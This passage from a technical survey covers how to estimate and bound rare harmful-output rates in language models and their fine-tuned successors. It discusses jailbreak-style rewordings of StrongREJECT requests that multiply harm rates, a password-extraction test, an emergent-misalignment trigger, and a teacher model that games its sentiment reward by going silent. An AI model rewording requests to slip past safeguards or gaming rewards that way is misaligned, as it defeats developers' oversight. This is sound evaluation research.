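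The limit of K doesn't apply to a model outside the pool. A new model may give an answer that none of the ten ever gives, which makes its ratio infinite. The limit still holds for a blend that picks one of the ten at random and uses its answer, but fine-tuning on new examples doesn't produce such a blend.

Collecting test data to cover every conceivable successor doesn't work either. Any dataset leaves some texts almost entirely uncovered, as the earlier count of 20-token texts showed, and a successor could write one of them.

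Xie and colleagues developed coverability for a learner that collects its own data. They prove that when coverability is low, such a learner can efficiently find a good policy without knowing the ideal data distribution, if its class of value functions is Bellman complete. But the learner keeps running new policies, which a developer with a fixed dataset hopes to avoid.

One of their results, encouraging for agents, is that coverability doesn't increase when an environment presents the same underlying situation in many forms, such as one web page in a thousand layouts, as long as the situation can always be identified from the form. Variety in a model's own writing can increase coverability, because the wording is part of the action.

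### Sampling from a less safe model

To estimate a harm rate, the dataset has to cover only harmful outputs. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), importance sampling has to cover only the outputs that contribute to the average, and harmless outputs contribute zero. The ideal sampler would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the model under test. Every weighted label would then equal the harm rate, so one sample would be enough, but sampling from that distribution is generally infeasible.

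The deliberately unsafe version that Angell and colleagues sample from approximates this ideal. For each request x, they draw k answers from this variant s and calculate

Ĥ(x) = (1/k) Σ [π(yᵢ | x) / s(yᵢ | x)] h(x, yᵢ)

where π is the model under test, or target. To check the results, they also sampled each of five safety-trained models directly, 10,000 times for each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests.

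| Requests with at least one harmful answer | Most likely answer only | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

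With 500 to 1,000 answers from the less safe variant, Angell and colleagues generally matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts in reply to harmless questions. The weighted method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

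However, 10,000 direct samples can't verify very small probabilities. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer produces only one on average in that many samples. Angell and colleagues excluded every request for which direct sampling found no harm from the comparison. So their smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request, have no independent check.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested rarer events, chosen because they had reliable reference probabilities to check the estimates against. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, which concerned whether certain tokens appear in the output, their sampler was on average over 800 times as efficient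 as direct sampling, after accounting for its training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability. These results don't show how well the method would find harmful advice in a large model.

They also describe how such a sampler can give misleading estimates. It may produce many harmful outputs of one kind while almost never producing another kind that the target produces more often. Most estimates are then too low, and an occasional one is far too high because a single output gets a very large weight. A sample can therefore contain many harmful outputs and still have poor coverage.

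Better calculations can reduce the noise, but only modestly so far. Re and colleagues use the next-token probabilities that a model already computes when it generates or scores text. In their rare-event test, using these probabilities reduced the variance of an existing importance-sampling estimate by a median of 12%.

### Reusing the samples for a successor

Angell and colleagues tuned a separate variant for each target, using 10% of the requests, and drew new samples from it. They did not reuse the samples collected for one target to evaluate a fine-tuned version of it. The formula would allow this. The developer could reuse the saved answers, their harm labels and the variant's probabilities, and would only need to calculate how likely the fine-tuned version is to write each saved answer.

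In the three-answer example, suppose a less safe variant gives the harmful answer 20% of the time. A set of 500 samples from it would contain about 100 harmful ones. For the earlier model, each harmful sample would have a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, giving an estimated harm rate of 0.0001. For the successor, each would have a weight of 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, giving an estimate of 0.01. Both estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 9% of their value. Reweighting 10,000 of the earlier model's own outputs gave a standard deviation as large as the successor's harm rate.

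To reuse samples in this way, a developer would have to:

- keep every answer, its label and its exact probability under the variant
- compute the successor's probability for each answer under its release settings
- make sure that the variant gives every kind of harmful answer the successor gives, and often enough

The last condition is the hardest to meet because the developer tuned the variant to resemble the earlier model. Suppose fine-tuning also teaches the successor a second harmful answer, which it gives 5% of the time and the variant never gives. The successor's true harm rate is now 6%, but the saved samples still give an estimate of about 1%. A valid upper bound would have to count everything the variant might have missed as harmful. It is safer to build a new variant from the successor and sample again, which takes less work than direct sampling but requires new data.

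The search for harmful behaviour also has to be repeated for each model. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, explore an agent's possible actions as a branching tree and concentrate on the branches that seem most dangerous. On 72 tasks with four models, this found unsafe behaviour that a single run had missed. But they define the score for one fixed combination of model, sampling settings, prompt, environment and judge, so a new model needs a new search. The score is the share of explored branches that are safe, and because the search favours unsafe branches, it is not a harm rate.

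### How much the wording of a request matters

A dataset that covers a later model's answers to one request may reveal little about its answers when that request is reworded. Angell and colleagues tested 25 rewordings of each request and found that the probability of harm often varied by several orders of magnitude across them.

Direct sampling on 100 of the requests, with 100 answers each, confirmed the effect. In the original wording, 11% of the requests got at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61% in the worst of the 25 rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

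Some of the increase may come from changes in meaning. One original asked for household cleaners "that I could use to poison my neighbor's dog", while the rewording asked which ones might poison the dog, which a worried neighbour could ask. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent, but the worst of the 25 rewordings is more likely than the others to have changed the meaning.

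Even so, one wording can dominate an average. If users chose equally often among the 25 rewordings of the request about xenophobic attitudes, the 28% for the worst one would alone make the average at least 0.28/25, or 1.1%, which is about 86,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A test set with one wording per request can still give a fair overall average if those wordings are a random sample of what users write, but it can't show that any particular request is safe.

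### Forecasting the worst request

A developer can't test every request that users will send, and even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it in four steps:

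1. Measure each test request's elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one request in n would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

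Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a probability above 1 in a million of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. If p is the probability for the worst of n requests, the magnitude of ln p on the fitted line shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold. The forecast probability is then about 0.2% for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, even though a single answer to each test request would almost certainly have shown no harm.

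Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They extrapolated from between 100 and 1,000 requests to as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse: the average error was a factor of about 250, and the forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

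To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. A smaller experiment used sampled answers, which come closer to real harm, and its average error was only a factor of about 1.5. But these forecasts are for the worst request, whereas a harm rate is an average over requests. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among n requests, which is more closely tied to the harm rate. With 1,000 test requests, that forecast was off by an average factor of about 20.

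Angell and colleagues use their estimates without fitting a line. If F(τ) is the share of tested requests with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. However, a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both parts, so the test did not involve new topics. The formula also gives zero chance that a later request will exceed the highest probability in the test set, however many requests follow.

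Both methods assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt to a model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found large errors even without such a change. They applied the line-fitting method to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

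They identify two causes besides random noise. The true curve may bend away from the line, or the test set may lack a rare and dangerous kind of request. If that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 requests, a test set of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing it, while a million requests after release would include about 100. They also prove that two distributions of requests can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence and still have very different worst cases once the number of requests is large enough.

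The shape of the curve also depends on the model, so a line fitted for the earlier model doesn't apply to its successor. Schwarzer and Niekum show this by fine-tuning models to make the forecasts more accurate. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Training that changed the model very little, with a KL divergence of 0.00046, lowered the highest leak probability on new passwords by a factor of about 400 on average. In another run, without a safeguard against raising the risk, training also made the forecasts more accurate but raised the highest leak probability from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A developer can reuse the test requests but has to measure the successor's probabilities and fit the line again.

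## Can a fine-tuned model be kept close enough for the old data to apply?

A developer can restrict the successor to outputs that the existing data cover, instead of collecting data that cover many possible successors. If no output is more than C times as likely under the successor as under the earlier model, the successor's harm rate is at most C times the earlier model's rate q. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't provide a known C, but some other ways of making a new model from an old one do.

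### Choosing among the earlier model's own outputs

In best-of-N selection, the earlier model writes N answers to a prompt, a scoring program called a reward model ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. The user can see a given answer only if at least one of the N draws produces it. The chance of that is at most N times the earlier model's probability of giving the answer, so the density ratio never exceeds N.

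Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a random answer from the earlier model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores lower. If no two answers tie,

π_N(y | x) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

The difference F − F⁻ is the earlier model's probability of y, and the difference between their Nth powers is at most N times as large. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence from the earlier model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For N = 100, the bound is 3.6 nats.

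The limit on the ratio is much more useful here than the limit on KL. Suppose 10,000 clean outputs show that q is below 0.0003. The ratio limit of 100 then bounds the harm rate of best-of-100 at 0.03, while a KL divergence of 3.6 nats alone would allow a harm rate of 0.53. The bound of 0.03 is also close to the true worst case. If the reward model ranked every harmful answer above every harmless one, the user would see harm whenever any of the 100 draws was harmful, which has a probability of up to 0.0296.

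The limit holds only while the system keeps selecting answers in this way. Developers also train new models to imitate the selected answers, as Meta did for Llama 2, and these models can produce answers that the selection procedure never would.

A quantilizer, which Taylor studied in 2016, ranks the earlier model's possible outputs by reward and picks at random from the top fraction f. Outputs in that fraction become 1/f times as likely, and all others become impossible. For the top 1%, the ratio is 100, so the bound is again 0.03. To bound the harm rate at 0.001 with the same test data, the developer would have to sample from the top 30%.

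A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers and choosing one of the ten best at random. The expected number of copies of any given answer among the draws is 1,000 times its probability. Each copy has at most a 1 in 10 chance of being chosen, so the answer's chance of being chosen is still at most 100 times its original probability.

### The optimum of KL-regularised training

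Many developers train language models to maximise reward minus a penalty b times the KL divergence from the earlier model. The best possible solution has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward and Z(x) is the average of exp(r/b) over the earlier model's answers to x. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the ratio can't exceed exp(R/b). For R = 1 and b = 0.1, this limit is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the developer would need about 66 million clean outputs from the earlier model to bound the harm rate at 0.001. With b = 1, the limit is about 2.7, and 10,000 clean outputs would give a bound of 0.0008.

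The ratio gets near exp(R/b) only if high-reward answers were rare before training. If 1% of the earlier model's answers to a prompt have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, Z is about 221 and no ratio exceeds 100. A developer can estimate Z by scoring a sample of the earlier model's answers.

However, the formula describes the goal of training, not the resulting model. Korbak and Perez (2022) make this distinction in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showing that this kind of training approximates a Bayesian posterior, with the earlier model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the network and the training run. Beirami and colleagues add that in practice developers can solve the problem only on average over a set of prompts, not for each prompt separately.

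Because rare outputs add little to the KL divergence, the penalty also does little to prevent large ratios on them. At b = 0.1, raising the probability of a harmful answer a millionfold, from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000, increases the penalty by only about 0.001 units of reward, which training noise could easily mask.

### Clipping the ratio after training

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, enforce a limit when the model is used, so the successor can come from any training method. The developer needs labelled outputs from an earlier model whose harm rate is within some tolerance α, and must be able to compute each output's probability under both models. The method then works as follows:

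1. **Clip.** Choose a limit β and lower the successor's probability of each answer to at most β times the earlier model's.
2. **Renormalise.** The clipped probabilities add up to some number ψ, which is at most 1. Divide them all by ψ.
3. **Calibrate.** Start with a β so small that the result is just the earlier model, then raise it in steps. At each step, weight the recorded harm labels by the density ratio of the clipped model. Add an imaginary harmful output with the largest possible weight, and take the weighted average.
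4. **Stop** when this average first exceeds α, and use the last β before that.
5. **Deploy by rejection sampling.** Draw an answer from the successor and accept it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π₁). If it fails, draw again.

In the three-answer example with β = 2, clipping changes only the harmful answer, lowering its probability from 0.01 to 0.0002. The total ψ is 0.9902, so renormalising raises the harmful answer's probability to 0.000202. The harm rate is about 50 times lower than without clipping, even though the system rejects only 1% of the successor's draws. If the developer knows only that q is below 0.0003, the bound on the harm rate is 0.0006, compared with 0.0106 for the unclipped successor.

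After renormalising, the largest possible ratio is β/ψ, not β. The difference is small in this example but can be very large when the models are far apart. Suppose every answer the successor gives is 22,000 times as likely as it was under the earlier model. Clipping at β = 100 divides all of these probabilities by 220, and renormalising multiplies them by 220 again. The clipped model is therefore identical to the successor, except that the system has to draw 220 answers on average for each one it accepts.

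The calibration in step 3 allows for this because it uses the renormalised probabilities. But a developer who simply picks β = 100 and multiplies q by 100 gets a false bound. The developer can avoid this by drawing from the successor only once and using the earlier model's answer if that draw fails. The probability of an answer is then at most βπ₀ from the successor's draw plus π₀ from the fallback, so its ratio to π₀ never exceeds β + 1.

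### A guarantee on average

The theorem behind Conformal Policy Control limits the expected harm rate, averaged over prompts and over the calibration datasets that the developer might have drawn. For harm labels of 0 and 1 and a tolerance below one half, the limit is

α + (1 − α) ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, relative to its size, when one calibration record is replaced by another. This is weaker than a 95% bound. With a tolerance of 0.001 and ε = 0, one dataset in 20 could lead to a harm rate of 0.02 as long as the others led to none.

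The same difference appears with a clean corpus of 10,000 outputs. The recorded labels add nothing to the weighted average, so the result depends only on the imaginary harmful output. If that output has a weight of 10, its share of the total weight is about 10/10,010, which just meets a tolerance of 0.001. With the same ratio limit of 10, the 95% bound on q gives 0.003.

The ε term matters more for rare harm than for common failures. If swapping one record changes β by 1% on average, ε is 0.01 and the guaranteed bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.011. The theorem assumes exact weights, but Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice. They treat data from several past models as coming from a single mixture. They also estimate the largest weight from a sample, which may not contain the output with the largest ratio.

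Their experiments involve much higher tolerances than a harm bound would need:

- **Medical answers.** The researchers filtered individual claims out of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to medical questions, with target shares of false claims from 0.5% to 10%. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the method met every target and kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives. This tested a related calibration method for filters, not the clipping of a model.
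- **Choosing training data.** An algorithm started with 48 records from a dataset on robot arms, aircraft wings or medical spending, and chose ten more to label. Clipping kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target, and in some cases the resulting predictions were better than without it. The researchers had constructed the rule for which choices were forbidden.
- **Designing sequences.** A 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design. Without clipping, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Clipping reduced this, and tolerances above 60% slightly improved the designs, probably because fewer proposals were wasted.

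The third experiment shows that the method works on a fine-tuned language model, though a tiny one. None of the experiments tests whether the method can keep a harm rate below 1 in 1,000.

### Testing a new policy instead of restricting it

Earlier work on safe policy improvement, such as the 2015 algorithm by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, mostly addresses whether to release a new policy. Seldonian algorithms, introduced in 2019, use the same kind of high-confidence test for other constraints, such as a 5% limit on the probability of harm, and return no solution if the evidence is too weak.

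These methods give the high-probability guarantee that Conformal Policy Control lacks, but when harm is rare they would often return no model. In the three-answer example, the best of the earlier bounds from weighted records was 0.034, so a test using it would reject the successor at any tolerance below 0.034. Prinster and colleagues point out that their method can make an unsafe model usable by restricting it, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

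Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, tried a release test on MountainCar, a standard simulation in which a car must climb a hill. In each of up to ten rounds, they took 300 new recordings of the old policy, used 20 to train a new policy, and used the other 280 to calculate lower bounds on the new policy's performance. Two of their three training methods produced better policies than the old one. A bound based on importance sampling never detected the improvement. A bound based only on a learned model of the environment and a bound that combined such a model with importance sampling both did, in one case by the fourth round. All three bounds came from bootstrapping, so the true error rate may be higher than the stated 5%.

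Another approach, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), restricts the policy during training. The new policy keeps the old one's probability for an action wherever the data contain too few examples of that action in that situation. This suits problems with a few thousand situations. But almost every text of more than a few sentences is unique, so the method would leave a language model nearly unchanged if applied directly.

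### What a tight limit costs

To bound the successor's harm rate at 0.001 with a ratio limit of 100, the developer needs about 300,000 clean outputs from the earlier model, compared with 3,000 for a direct test of the successor. The developer can reuse the old data for any number of successors that stay within the limit, but this saves grading only when the number of successors exceeds the ratio limit, which is about 100 in this case.

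The limit applies to good outputs as well as harmful ones. If the earlier model solves a problem 20% of the time, a successor with a ratio limit of 2 solves it at most 40% of the time. If the earlier model solves it once in 10,000 tries, the successor solves it at most twice in 10,000. A tight limit therefore leaves room to change the model's style or make fairly common good answers more common, but it rules out teaching the model something new.

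These methods also require more computation. Best-of-100 generates 100 answers for each one the user sees. Rejection sampling needs an average of 1/ψ draws from the successor, or β/ψ if the draws come from the earlier model. Falling back on the earlier model after one rejected draw takes less computation, but the developer still has to run both models for every answer.

### Long conversations and unfamiliar prompts

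Because ratios multiply, a limit of 2 on each turn of a conversation allows a ratio of about 10¹⁵ over 50 turns. Ratios also multiply within a single answer if the system selects the best of several continuations for each block of text. With ten blocks and four candidates per block, the limit is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

The developer can instead limit the product of the per-turn ratios over the whole conversation. A limit of 100 spread evenly over 50 turns allows a ratio of about 1.1 per turn, which could raise a 20% success rate at any one turn only to about 22%. The system could also allow a ratio of 2 for six turns, for a product of 64, and then use the earlier model for the rest. Switching models preserves the bound but gives up the successor's improvements in long conversations, where an agent may need them most.

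New prompts cause a different problem, since q describes only the prompts in the old test. Prinster and colleagues assume that the distribution of prompts is stable. They suggest statistical monitoring to detect a change in it, and say that a developer may then have to recalibrate, which requires new data.

A limit that the system enforces on every prompt still gives some protection, because the successor's chance of harm on any prompt is at most C times the earlier model's. This covers triggers that fine-tuning introduced, such as the request for a Python string after training on insecure code. If the original GPT-4o misbehaves on such requests at most once in 1,000 answers, a ratio limit of 3 would keep the rate at or below 0.3% instead of 22.3%, even if nobody knew about the trigger. The limit wouldn't help with a trigger that the earlier model already had.

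### Staying close to a model that imitates people

Developers often use a KL penalty to prevent behaviour that the reward fails to discourage. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty is unreliable when the reference model is only an imitation of people whose behaviour the developer trusts.

Training a model to predict people's actions makes it give reasonable probability to what they do, but it can still give some probability to what they would never do. In the simplest example by Cohen and colleagues, people never take a certain action, while the imitating model and the fine-tuned model both take it with the same tiny probability. The KL divergence from the fine-tuned model to the imitating model is zero, but from the fine-tuned model to the people it is infinite.

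Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on shorter ones. Such a predictor always leaves some probability that people will behave normally until something unprecedented happens and then follow a simple new rule. If describing this exception takes k extra bits, it gets at least 2⁻ᵏ of the weight of the normal explanation. A fine-tuned model can therefore switch to the new rule and follow it indefinitely with a total KL divergence from the predictor of about 0.7k nats, or about 14 nats for 20 bits. More training data hardly help, because simple events that have never happened before remain possible.

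Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument by training a model based on Mixtral to play a teacher. The reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies, with an empty reply scored as neutral, 0.5. They capped the model's KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, because a fixed penalty had either failed to restrain it or prevented it from learning. With the 20-nat cap, the model learned to say nothing, which made the student say nothing too. With the 10-nat cap, it did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching better in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 84.7% with the 10-nat version.

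The silent teacher was unhelpful, not dangerous, and the experiment didn't test the claim about ideal predictors. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that real models are far from that ideal. But the experiment shows that a model can use most of its KL allowance on one early change and then behave very differently while adding little further divergence. They therefore recommend limiting total divergence instead of divergence per token.

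The argument doesn't undermine a ratio bound whose q comes from the earlier model's own outputs, because that bound doesn't depend on whether the model resembles people. The argument applies if a developer assumes that the earlier model is safe because its human-written training text was harmless. It also applies to unfamiliar prompts, where nobody has measured q and an imitating model has the least evidence about what people would do.

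Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people would give, and the remaining probability is the chance of requesting a person's help. If one of the plausible models correctly describes the trusted people's behaviour, a fine-tuned model is guaranteed to be at least as close to those people as it is to the reference. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model.
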